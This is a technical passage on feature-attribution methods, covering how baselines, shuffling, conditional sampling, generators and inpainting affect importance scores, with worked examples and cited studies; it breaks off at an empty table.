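If we rescale age as a = (age − 50)/10, a typical step in preparing data for a network, the same function becomes f = 5 + a. The patient has a = 2 and the output is still 7, but setting a to zero changes it to 5, so age now gets an importance of 2.

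The scaling can change which feature ranks first. Suppose the model also includes systolic blood pressure, so that f = 0.1 × age + 0.02 × pressure, and the patient's pressure is 150. Setting pressure to zero lowers the output by 3. Setting age to zero lowers it by 7 if the records hold raw ages, which makes age the more important feature, but by only 2 if they hold rescaled ages, which makes pressure more important.

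For any linear model, the importance of a feature is its weight times its distance from the baseline. If the baseline is zero, recording age in months instead of years does not change the importance, because the distance grows by a factor of 12, the weight shrinks by the same factor, and zero months is the same age as zero years. The importance changes only if the new units put zero at a different point, as happens when temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. An investigator can avoid this problem by choosing the baseline in the original units, for example an age of 50, and converting it along with the data. This makes the importance independent of the scaling, but the investigator still has to justify choosing 50.

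Categories raise the same difficulty. If a table records men as 0 and women as 1, setting the field to zero records every woman as a man and leaves the men unchanged. Many systems instead use one column per category, with a 1 in the column that applies. Setting all the columns to zero describes an item with no category. Sundararajan and colleagues did this to atom types in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, which left atoms with no type. They acknowledge that such inputs don't describe molecules, but argue that they are still acceptable inputs because the network treats its inputs as continuous numbers and all the values lie between zero and one.

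### Features that already equal the baseline

If a feature already has the baseline value, replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. Its leave-one-out importance and Shapley value are both zero, because v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. Men in that table would therefore never receive any importance for their sex. Likewise, covering a black dog with a black square leaves the picture unchanged, so the dog seems not to matter.

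Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, has the same property. It compares an input x with a baseline x′ by moving in a straight line from one to the other and adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral runs from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1) and gives the average gradient for feature i along that line. The first factor multiplies this average by the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. The scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

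Suppose a single feature x has the value 4, and the function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 above that. The gradient at 4 is zero, which would suggest that the feature doesn't matter. From a baseline of 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for a quarter of the distance and 0 for the rest, so its average is ¼ and the score is 4 × ¼ = 1. With a baseline of 2, the gradient is zero all the way, so the score is zero. The score is also zero whenever xᵢ = x′ᵢ, whatever the gradients are, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

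Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied how the baseline affects these scores, mainly using the ImageNet classifier Inception V4. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. When they changed the baseline to another colour, pixels of that colour lost their importance instead, even where they belonged to the main object. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows the same problem with black pixels on the same network. Sturmfels and colleagues also give the example of a patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be life-threatening. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar would get no credit for the model's prediction of danger.

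These zeros can be defended, because the score describes the difference between the input and the baseline, and a black pixel does not differ from a black baseline. But a reader of the map will want to know whether the whale's black skin helped the network recognise a whale, and a score of zero suggests that it did not.

Sturmfels and colleagues tried several baselines that have no single colour. One, the maximum-distance baseline, makes each pixel as different as possible from the original while staying within the valid range. No pixel can equal its baseline, so none is overlooked for matching it. However, this baseline resembles an exaggerated negative of the image, bright where the original is dark, so it still contains much of the picture. With uniform random noise, some pixels will match their baseline by chance. Averaging over many draws reduces this effect but multiplies the computation.

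They compared the baselines in two tests but did not name a best one. In the first, they ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images by importance, replaced the highest-ranked ones and recorded how fast the score for the correct class fell. Uniform noise did well, as did a version that averages over baselines drawn from the training images. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring them. The test needs its own removal rule, so it may favour explanations built on a similar one. In the second test, they removed a box around the centre of importance in each map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

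Choosing the baseline whose attribution map looks most sensible does not solve the problem either. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after altering one corner of each image so that its brightness indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a neat outline of the digit, while the attributions highlighted the corner. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network depended on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline is blind to black pixels, so it would have given the corner no importance in images of a 0.

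### Five removal rules compared on text

Hase and colleagues compared removal rules by how much they disturb a classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, on two tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. For each combination of model and task, they trained ten copies with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the copies' accuracy.

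They tested the mask token, the zero embedding and three rules that do not use a constant. The attention mask keeps the model's layers from attending to the removed tokens. Slicing out deletes the tokens and joins the remaining ones. Marginalizing, a form of conditional fill-in, uses a language model to generate replacements and combines the predictions for them.

The attention mask and the mask token performed best. The table shows the largest accuracy lead, in percentage points, that the better of these two had over the third-best rule.

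| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 | 4.72 |

The differences from the weaker rules were larger. For BERT on SST-2, the zero embedding was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token, which is evidence against the recommendation to use zeros for text. The differences nearly disappeared for models that Hase and colleagues had also trained on masked inputs. For ordinary models, they recommend the attention mask or the mask token.

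Marginalizing was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule, but the comparison was unequal. For the other four rules, Hase and colleagues removed ten different random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority vote of the ten predictions. For marginalizing, they removed only one set, to save computation. When 80% of the tokens are removed, a single prediction uses a fifth of the text, whereas about 89% of the tokens are kept in at least one of the ten inputs to the vote. The gap is therefore poor evidence against conditional fill-in.

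They use accuracy as a proxy for how far the altered inputs lie from the training distribution. Every rule removes tokens at random and at the same rates, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to the substitute. This is reasonable for the mask token and the zero embedding, which leave the other words in their places. It is less convincing for slicing out, which also erases the information about where words were removed and how many. Some of its lower accuracy may come from losing this information rather than from inputs being farther from the training distribution.

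High accuracy doesn't prove that an input is ordinary for the model either. Attributions usually depend on changes in the predicted probability, and a substitute can move a probability from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label. Accuracy also doesn't directly measure the main concern of Hase and colleagues, that outputs for unfamiliar inputs depend on the random seed and not on anything the model learned from data. One could measure this by giving all ten models the same masked sentence and comparing their outputs. High accuracy is therefore only weak evidence for a substitute, although lower accuracy than another rule gives is a good reason to distrust it.

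### Missingness bias and how to measure it

Errors on altered inputs often favour certain labels, so averaging can't be relied on to remove them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* introduced the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the substitute itself rather than by the loss of information. In the paper's experiments, blacking out parts of photographs made an image classifier drift towards labels such as "crossword puzzle". These labels fit the pattern of black squares, whereas the "tennis ball" label reported by Zeiler and Fergus named an object in the picture.

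In the brain scans of Sridhar and colleagues, predictions drifted towards "healthy" even when they left the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, intact. If each black patch lowered the tumour score by the same amount, every patch's attribution would be inflated equally and the ranking of patches would not change. If the effect depends on a patch's position or on how many others are already black, the ranking can change too.

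Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias in four steps. They run the model on a set of unaltered inputs and count how often it predicts each label. They remove features at random from the same kind of inputs, run the model again and count the labels again. They turn both counts into fractions, and then calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

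D = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the fraction of masked inputs that receive label k, and qₖ is the fraction of clean inputs that do. The sum runs over all labels. Suppose a model calls half of the clean scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but calls only 20% of the masked scans "tumour". Then

D = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.18 + 0.38 = 0.19

D would be zero if the fractions were the same for masked and clean scans. It becomes infinite if the model gives some masked input a label it never gives a clean one, which can easily happen with 1,000 classes and a small sample.

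Sridhar and colleagues call the KL measure the typical way to quantify missingness bias, although the main experiments in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* used other measures, such as how often individual predictions change. Using the KL measure, Sridhar's team found that no simple change of substitute worked reliably across their datasets. They tried the average colour instead of black for medical images, and deleting words instead of inserting a placeholder for exam questions given to Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024.

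D compares only totals, so a low D does not show that the predictions are accurate. In the example above, a model that labelled each masked scan by coin toss would label about half of them "tumour" and have a D close to zero, as would a model that swapped the two labels on every scan.

D can also be high for an ideal model. Suppose 70% of the scans are healthy, the model labels all the clean ones correctly, and every patch is then hidden. An ideal model would label every blank scan "healthy", because that is the most probable label, and D would be ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting labels avoids this problem, because an ideal model would give each blank scan a 30% probability of a tumour, which matches the tumour rate in the clean scans. Detecting the coin-tossing model requires comparing its prediction for each masked scan with its prediction for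 the original, preferably after hiding only regions that a radiologist has marked as irrelevant.

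## Replacing a feature with values from other examples

An average or a shade of grey may be a value that no real example has. An investigator can avoid this by copying the missing value from another example in the dataset, which is how marginal fill-in usually works. Its best-known form is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that average the outputs of many decision trees. The method works for any model, including a neural network.

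### Permutation importance and the KernelSHAP average

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature:

1. Run the model on a set of records with known outcomes and calculate its average loss.
2. Shuffle the column for feature j, so that each record receives the value of a randomly chosen record. Leave the other columns as they are.
3. Run the model on the shuffled records and calculate the average loss again.
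4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.

In symbols,

PIⱼ = (1/N) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where N is the number of records, yᵢ is the true outcome for record i, L is the loss and x̃ᵢ is record i after the shuffle. A feature that the model ignores scores exactly zero. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such measures, advises repeating the shuffle to stabilise the score.

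KernelSHAP uses the same substitution to explain a single prediction. To estimate v(S), it keeps the patient's own values for the features in S and copies the rest from K other examples in turn:

v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ f(x_S, x⁽ᵏ⁾_rest)

The copied values in each term come from one example, so they fit each other but may not fit the patient's own values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) justifies using this average in place of its conditional definition by assuming that the features are independent.

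After estimating v for many subsets, KernelSHAP fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features S contains. Each subset has the weight

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the regression coefficients equal to the Shapley values. The proof holds for any v, so it lends no support to the independence assumption. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that the shap package mainly estimates marginal Shapley values, while another package, shapr, estimates conditional ones. Anyone who picks a package has therefore usually picked a removal rule as well.

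### Realistic values in impossible combinations

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. If a dataset has 500 men and 500 women, and 20 of the women are pregnant, shuffling the pregnancy column assigns an average of ten of those pregnancies to men. The model is then tested on pregnant men, although no training example combined those two otherwise ordinary values.

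*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) explains that gamma-ray astronomers calculate one feature, the density of light in a camera image, from three others, the image's total light, width and length. Shuffling the density alone therefore gives nearly every record a value inconsistent with the other three.

Ordinary correlation is enough to produce strange records, as the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9 showed.

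### Hooker and Mentch's simulation

To see how such records affect the scores, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known formula with ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and every feature was uniform between 0 and 1. All were independent except x₁ and x₂, which were linked with a Gaussian copula. Sampling from this copula involves drawing two correlated normal variables and converting each to its percentile, which gives two uniform features that tend to rise and fall together.

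They generated 2,000 observations with a copula correlation of either 0 or 0.9 and fitted a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear model. They did this 50 times, ranked the features from least important (1) to most important (10) each time, and averaged the ranks. A model that had learned the formula exactly would have these scores at either correlation:

| Features | Coefficient | Permutation importance | Rank |
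|---|---|---|---|
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| x₁ to x₅ | 1 | 0.167 | 4 to 8, tied |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

With independent features, all three models reproduced this order. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and frequently above x₉. When both ranked above x₉, they took places 8 and 9 and x₉ dropped to 7. The linear models kept the correct order.

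In another experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of observations from 100 to 5,000, and averaged over 20 runs. In small samples, correlation made x₁ and x₂ look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and in that case the average rank never fell below 5. Their text gives 5 as the correct rank, but it should be 4, because three features now have a coefficient of 0.8 and share places 3, 4 and 5.

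Such errors matter when someone uses the scores to choose features. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) give an example in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revised version of the paper. An analyst who repeatedly discards the lowest-scoring feature and refits the model may keep a group of correlated features that each add little and discard more useful ones.

### Why the linear models kept the right order

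Hooker and Mentch prove a theorem that accounts for the linear models. Suppose a model fitted by least squares has the coefficient β̂ⱼ for feature j, and the shuffle replaces the value a with b. The output changes by β̂ⱼ(b − a), whatever values the other features have. If the model's error on that record was e, its squared error becomes

(e − β̂ⱼ(b − a))² = e² − 2eβ̂ⱼ(b − a) + β̂ⱼ²(b − a)²

Subtracting the original loss removes e². The middle term averages to zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature. The average of (b − a)² for two randomly chosen values is twice the variance, so

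PIⱼ = 2 β̂ⱼ² Var(xⱼ)

A uniform feature between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, which gives the score of 0.167 for a coefficient of 1. For a given coefficient, the score does not depend on the correlation between features. Correlation can still make the fitted coefficients unstable, and a fit such as 101x₁ − 100x₂ would give both features very large scores. But in this simulation the noise was low and the sample large, so the standard error of the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ was about 0.02.

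Hooker and Mentch conclude that the distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model. If the features are independent, the shuffled records follow the same distribution as the real ones, so even a flexible model was trained on similar examples. If the model is linear, the shuffled records may be unlike any in the data, but raising x₁ by one unit still adds β̂₁ to the output. The linear models had an advantage in this test because the true formula was linear. If it had been curved, they would also have given wrong outputs far from the data.

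### What a model computes where it has no data

Extrapolation means producing outputs for inputs beyond the training data. Training fits a model only to the training examples, so its output elsewhere depends on how that type of model continues the pattern. Hooker and Mentch illustrate this with a simpler formula, y = x₁ plus noise. A second feature, x₂, does not affect y but has a copula correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so the 200 training points lie close to the diagonal of a square.

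A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and outputs the average outcome of the training points in each. The region around x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.9 contains hardly any points, so the rectangle that covers it must extend to the data near one end of the diagonal or the other. If 70% of the trees group it with points near (0.1, 0.1) and output 0.1, while 30% group it with points near (0.9, 0.9) and output 0.9, the forest outputs 0.34 instead of the correct 0.1. Changing x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 has increased the error, so x₂ seems important even though it has no effect on the outcome.

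Neural networks extrapolate differently, and how they do so depends on their architecture. A network whose units level off for large inputs also levels off far from the data. One built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, continues in straight lines. The direction of those lines depends partly on the random initial weights, because there are few training examples in that region to correct them. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the simpler formula, their outputs varied much more away from the diagonal than along it. Under squared loss, this variation raises the average error whether the outputs are too high or too low, which inflates the importance of the shuffled feature. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, who study complex models such as deep networks, also warn that shuffling can make unimportant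 features look important when features are correlated.

Networks may not always have this problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation, again with 2,000 observations and 50 runs. Shuffling inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ for the random forests, but for the networks both scores stayed close to the values they have when the features are independent. These networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, so they had probably learned something close to the linear formula and extended it correctly to the empty corners. An investigator can't count on this extension being correct, however, because the new data had the same correlations as the training data and did not test those corners.

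Hooker and colleagues distinguish extrapolation error from another effect of shuffling. Even when applied to the true formula, shuffling treats x₁ and x₂ as if someone could change one without the other. Whether that is appropriate depends on the question, as discussed earlier for marginal fill-in as an intervention. Extrapolation adds an error for anyone who uses the trained model to learn about the true relationship, but not for an auditor who only wants to describe one fixed model. Because these explanations rely on unrealistic inputs, someone can also build a model that makes them misleading.

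### Shuffling only among similar records

Hooker and Mentch recommend either refitting the model without the feature, which a later section covers, or drawing the replacement value from the feature's distribution given the other features. In 2008, Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, a method of the second kind, for random forests. To apply it to age, an investigator sorts patients into bins by blood pressure, shuffles the ages within each bin and calculates the increase in loss as before. A patient with a blood pressure of 150 therefore receives the age of someone whose pressure is also near 150.

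*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that this becomes difficult with many features, because each bin must be large enough to contain several records. Dividing each of nine other features into just three ranges gives 19,683 bins, nearly ten times the number of observations in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. If the investigator makes the bins larger, very different records will share a bin and extrapolation will return. One way to avoid this is to condition on only some of the other features, such as sex when shuffling pregnancy, which *xplainfi* calls relative feature importance. Conditioning on no features gives ordinary permutation importance.

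Regression avoids bins. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes predicting the feature from all the others, then adding the residual (the actual value minus the predicted value) from a randomly chosen record. If a patient's other features predict an age of 62 and the borrowed residual is −5, the new age is 57. This works well if the residuals have the same distribution for every kind of patient. Otherwise it can produce impossible values, such as an age of −2 for a child.

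Restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, it replaces the variance in their formula with the variance that remains once the other features are known. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that this lowers the correct score for x₁ in the ten-feature simulation from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* calls such low scores a substantial underestimate of importance. They correctly measure what x₁ contributes beyond x₂, but would mislead someone who wants to know its coefficient. By contrast, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) notes that under ordinary shuffling, a redundant feature's permutation importance need not vanish even as its correlation with another feature approaches 1.

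A large gap between a feature's permutation and conditional scores does not prove extrapolation. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the two scores for x₁ differ by a factor of five even for the true formula, which has no extrapolation error. *TRIP* (2025) treats permutation scores far above conditional ones as a sign of extrapolation. It also offers a statistical test for inflated permutation scores, which distinguished correlated features from independent ones in simulations.

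Another option is to shuffle x₁ and x₂ together, so that both values come from the same record. In the simulation this creates no unusual records, because the pair is independent of the other eight features. With the true formula, the pair scores 2 × Var(x₁ + x₂), or about 0.63, well above the 0.375 for x₁₀. This importance would not be apparent from the conditional scores of x₁ and x₂, which are 0.033 each. Hooker and Mentch likewise advise examining correlated features jointly, though they would also refit the model.

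### Knockoffs and normal scores

Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 as a way to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, generated without using the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. To measure the importance of feature j, an investigator generates knockoffs for all the features at once, replaces feature j with its knockoff and calculates the increase in loss. Generating knockoffs for normally distributed features requires only their averages, variances and correlations. Other data require a model of the joint distribution, and if that model is wrong, the knockoffs can be unrealistic.

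Borgonovo and colleagues try to make real data look normal first. Their main method has four steps:

1. Convert each value to a normal score according to its percentile. The median becomes 0 and the 84th percentile becomes 1.
2. Predict the score of feature j from the scores of the other features, and calculate the residual for each record.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add one to each prediction.
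4. Convert the new scores back to ordinary values, using the percentiles of the original data.

Suppose a patient's age has a score of 1 and the other features predict 0.7, so the residual is 0.3. If we replace it with another patient's residual of −0.4, the new score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. This is the 62nd percentile, so the patient gets the age at that percentile in the data. The new age stays within the range of the data, however extreme the residual. A variant replaces steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs of the normal scores.

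Borgonovo and colleagues prove that both versions preserve the data's distribution if the data follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features' normal scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. This assumption excludes many kinds of dependence. For example, suppose x₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative and x₂ = x₁². Because x₂ does not reveal the sign of x₁, step 2 predicts a score of 0 for every record. Shuffling the residuals is then the same as shuffling x₁ without regard to x₂, and most of the new records violate x₂ = x₁².

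The ten-feature simulation meets the assumption by design, and both versions gave nearly correct conditional scores for the linear models and networks, and more variable ones for the forests. Borgonovo and colleagues also tested two scores based on accumulated local effects, which move a feature only to the edges of a small interval around its actual value. The first score averages the squared changes in output and was far from correct. The second averages the squared slopes and gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅. That is wrong as a conditional score, but it ranks the features by their coefficients, as Hooker and Mentch wanted, without testing the model far from its data.

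### A test on house prices

Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the 1978 Boston Housing data, which contain 506 records with 13 features. The regression included products of pairs of features, so Hooker and Mentch's theorem does not apply to it. The model explained about 92% of the variance in the test data, yet the permutation importance of ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, was about 220. Shuffling ZN therefore made the predictions far worse than always guessing the average house value, which would give a squared error of about 84.

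SHAP values for the same regression were just as extreme. One house had a value of $8,800 and a predicted price of $6,000, but its property tax rate received a SHAP value of $448,000. One of the altered inputs used to compute that SHAP value had a predicted price of about minus a million dollars.

Shuffling residuals on normal scores reduced the importance of ZN from 220 to 0.72, but knockoffs reduced it only to 54. If the data follows a Gaussian copula, the two methods should agree apart from estimation error, so this disagreement is a reason to doubt that it does. ZN is zero in most of the records, so those records have tied percentiles and ambiguous normal scores.

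For a neural network with two layers of seven units, the same four features scored highest under ordinary and restricted shuffling. However, the ordinary score for RAD, an index of access to highways, was about four times its score on shuffled residuals. Some of that difference may come from RAD's strong correlation with the tax rate rather than from extrapolation. The random forest's scores changed little, although forests were affected most in the ten-feature simulation. The type of model is therefore a poor guide to how much shuffling will distort its scores.

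Borgonovo and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of a model's predictions before and after the shuffle. For the regression, ordinary shuffling of ZN produced a long tail of extreme prices, which mostly disappeared when they restricted the shuffle. The check is easy, but it can miss errors in a random forest, because the forest's predictions are averages of training prices and so always look plausible.

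## Filling in values predicted from the remaining features

Shuffling within bins and shuffling residuals both become unreliable when there are many features or when their dependence is complicated. A more general way to carry out conditional fill-in is to fit a second model, a generator, which produces plausible values for the missing features given the remaining ones. If a patient's age is missing, the procedure goes as follows:

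1. Fit the generator to the training records.
2. Give it the patient's remaining values and draw K possible ages.
3. Run the network on the patient's record with each of these ages.
4. Average the K outputs.

This is the average that KernelSHAP uses, except that KernelSHAP takes its draws from records chosen without regard to the patient.

### Why one completion is not enough

Filling in a single best guess, such as the average age of similar patients, saves computation but has the same weakness as an average baseline: the network's output for the average input can differ from its average output. Suppose the network computes f = x² and, given the remaining features, x follows a standard normal distribution. The average x is 0, so the best guess gives an output of 0, but the average of x² is 1.

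A single random draw gives the right output on average but is very noisy. In this example, the output has a standard deviation of 1.41 across draws, so an average over K draws has a standard error of 1.41/√K, which is 0.45 for ten draws and 0.045 for a thousand.

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, describe two ways to fill in values, using terms from the statistics of missing data. Single imputation always fills in the same value for a given input, while multiple imputation draws values at random. In their experiments, multiple imputation led to more plausible selections of important features. Many image methods still fill in each removed region only once, because generating images is slow.

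### Generators for tabular data

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) kept KernelSHAP's regression and changed only how it samples values for the removed features. They proposed several sampling methods, which are available in the shapr package.

The Gaussian method treats all the features as jointly normal. It estimates their averages μ and their table of variances and covariances Σ from the training data, and then draws the missing features from a normal distribution with

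average = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_rest,rest − Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ Σ_S,rest

The subscripts mark the parts of Σ for the missing and the available features. Suppose age averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15, systolic blood pressure averages 130 with a standard deviation of 20, and their correlation is 0.5. For a patient with a pressure of 150, the method draws ages with an average of 50 + 0.5 × 15 × (150 − 130)/20 = 57.5 and a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 13.

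The copula method does the same with normal scores, then converts the results back to each feature's original scale, so a skewed feature stays skewed. Both methods work poorly for categories such as blood group, which have no natural place on a normal curve.

The empirical method copies the missing values from training records that resemble the patient. It calculates each record's distance D from the patient on the available features, allowing for their variances and correlations, and gives the record a weight of

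w = exp(−D² / 2σ²)

With σ = 0.1, records at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. The estimate of v(S) is a weighted average of the network's outputs over the records with the highest weights. A very large σ gives every record the same weight, which is marginal fill-in. If σ is very small, only close matches get meaningful weight, and there may be just two or three of them.

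Close matches become scarce as the number of available features grows. Aas and colleagues therefore also tried combining methods, using the empirical method when at most three features are available and the Gaussian or copula method when more are.

In one of their tests, they simulated ten skewed features with many extreme values. The outcome depended on nine of them through step functions. In each of ten rounds, they trained XGBoost, a model that sums the outputs of many decision trees, on 2,000 records and explained its predictions for 100 new ones. They knew the features' distribution, so they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values by simulation and measure each method's average error.

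| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (marginal fill-in) | 1.182 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical, then copula | 0.236 |
| Empirical, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The true values here are conditional by definition, so KernelSHAP's large error shows that marginal values approximate conditional ones poorly. It is not a reason to avoid marginal fill-in when marginal values are what someone wants. Which of the other methods is most accurate depends on the data. In simulations with three features, the Gaussian method was generally best when the features were normally distributed, while the empirical method was best when the records formed two distant clusters. A single normal distribution fitted to two clusters puts many of its draws in the gap between them.

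Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk most under the combined method and lowered it most under KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the true Shapley values for these data, but the explanation a bank would give that customer depends on the removal rule.

### Neural generators and large tabular models

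Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a record into a few numbers and a decoder network turns them back into a record. They added a third network, which receives only the available features and learns to predict the numbers the encoder would produce from the full record. To complete a record, one draws numbers from the third network's prediction and decodes them. The same trained networks work for every subset of features and every model trained on the same data.

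They judged a value function by the average squared difference between v(S) and f(x). This error can't reach zero, because an incomplete input doesn't determine the output, but it is smallest for the exact conditional average. The drug-use survey has ten yes-or-no features, so they could calculate the minimum directly, and it was 0.0436. The error was 0.0634 for marginal fill-in and 0.0536 for the autoencoder, so the autoencoder removed about half of marginal fill-in's avoidable error. A surrogate model, which a later section covers, reached 0.0441.

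A more recent approach also avoids drawing completions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table of examples, TabPFN predicts outcomes for new records without further training. For each subset S, TabPFN receives the available features and the outputs of the model to be explained, and its predicted output is used as v(S). This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

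TabPFN was the most accurate method on three of five real datasets. On one of them, which records eight features of abalone, a shellfish, its error was about 3% lower than that of the best earlier method, a variational autoencoder. TabPFN took four minutes on a graphics processor, while the autoencoder took about 12 hours on a conventional processor. On the other two datasets, tree-based regressions were more accurate because the models being explained were built from decision trees, so their outputs jump abruptly. One disadvantage of predicting v(S) directly is that it produces no completed records that an investigator could check for plausibility.

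### Words and image patches

A masked language model such as BERT is a ready-made generator for text, since it assigns a probability to every word that could fill a gap. Siwon Kim and colleagues proposed using one to explain text classifiers in 2020. For a single missing word, one can calculate the average as a sum over possible words:

v(S) = Σ p(word | rest of the text) × f(text with that word)

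Suppose a classifier gives "The film was good" a 0.95 probability of being favourable. We remove "good", and the language model predicts "good" with probability 0.5, "bad" with 0.3 and "long" with 0.2 in its place. If the classifier's outputs for these are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.40, then v(S) = 0.475 + 0.015 + 0.08 = 0.57, and the leave-one-out importance of "good" is 0.95 − 0.57 = 0.38.

The number of terms in the sum grows quickly when several words are missing. With a vocabulary of 30,000, two gaps have 900 million combinations, so one has to sample them instead. Drawing the words independently can produce mismatches, such as "Los York" from a text that could have mentioned either Los Angeles or New York. It is safer to fill the gaps one at a time, inserting each word before predicting the next. The low accuracy that Hase and colleagues reported for this kind of fill-in is based on an unequal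 comparison.

For images, Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced a similar method in 2017. It works like occlusion, but it fills each patch with pixels sampled from their distribution given the surrounding pixels, instead of with grey. Sarpong and Commey note that this makes the inputs more realistic but requires a model of that distribution. A model of small neighbourhoods can be fairly simple, because it only has to capture how nearby pixels go together. It can continue the grass or fur around a small hole, but it can't take into account what the rest of the photograph shows.

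### Inpainting

Inpainters are neural networks trained to fill holes in images, and they use much more of the picture. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses one in a method called FIDO, which searches for the smallest set of original pixels that preserves a classifier's prediction when the inpainter supplies the rest. FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being hidden. At each step, it hides pixels at random according to these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities to keep the label's score high with fewer original pixels. The search takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

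Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six kinds of fill on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and scored the results with two tests. The inpainter was best on the first, which gives better scores to small regions that the classifier still recognises after cropping and enlarging. It was worst on the second, which compares the region with a box that people have drawn around the object. Its error rate there was 57.0%, compared with 46.7% for filling holes with the average of nearby pixels and 46.9% for guessing a box in the middle of the image without using the classifier. Chang and colleagues argue that a classifier may need only a small part of an object, so its explanation need not match the box. That is reasonable, but it also makes the box test poor evidence for any of the fills.

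In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested the fills directly. They used a segmentation network to cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled each hole in four ways, and counted how often an Inception-v3 classifier still gave the correct label.

| Content of the bird's outline | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
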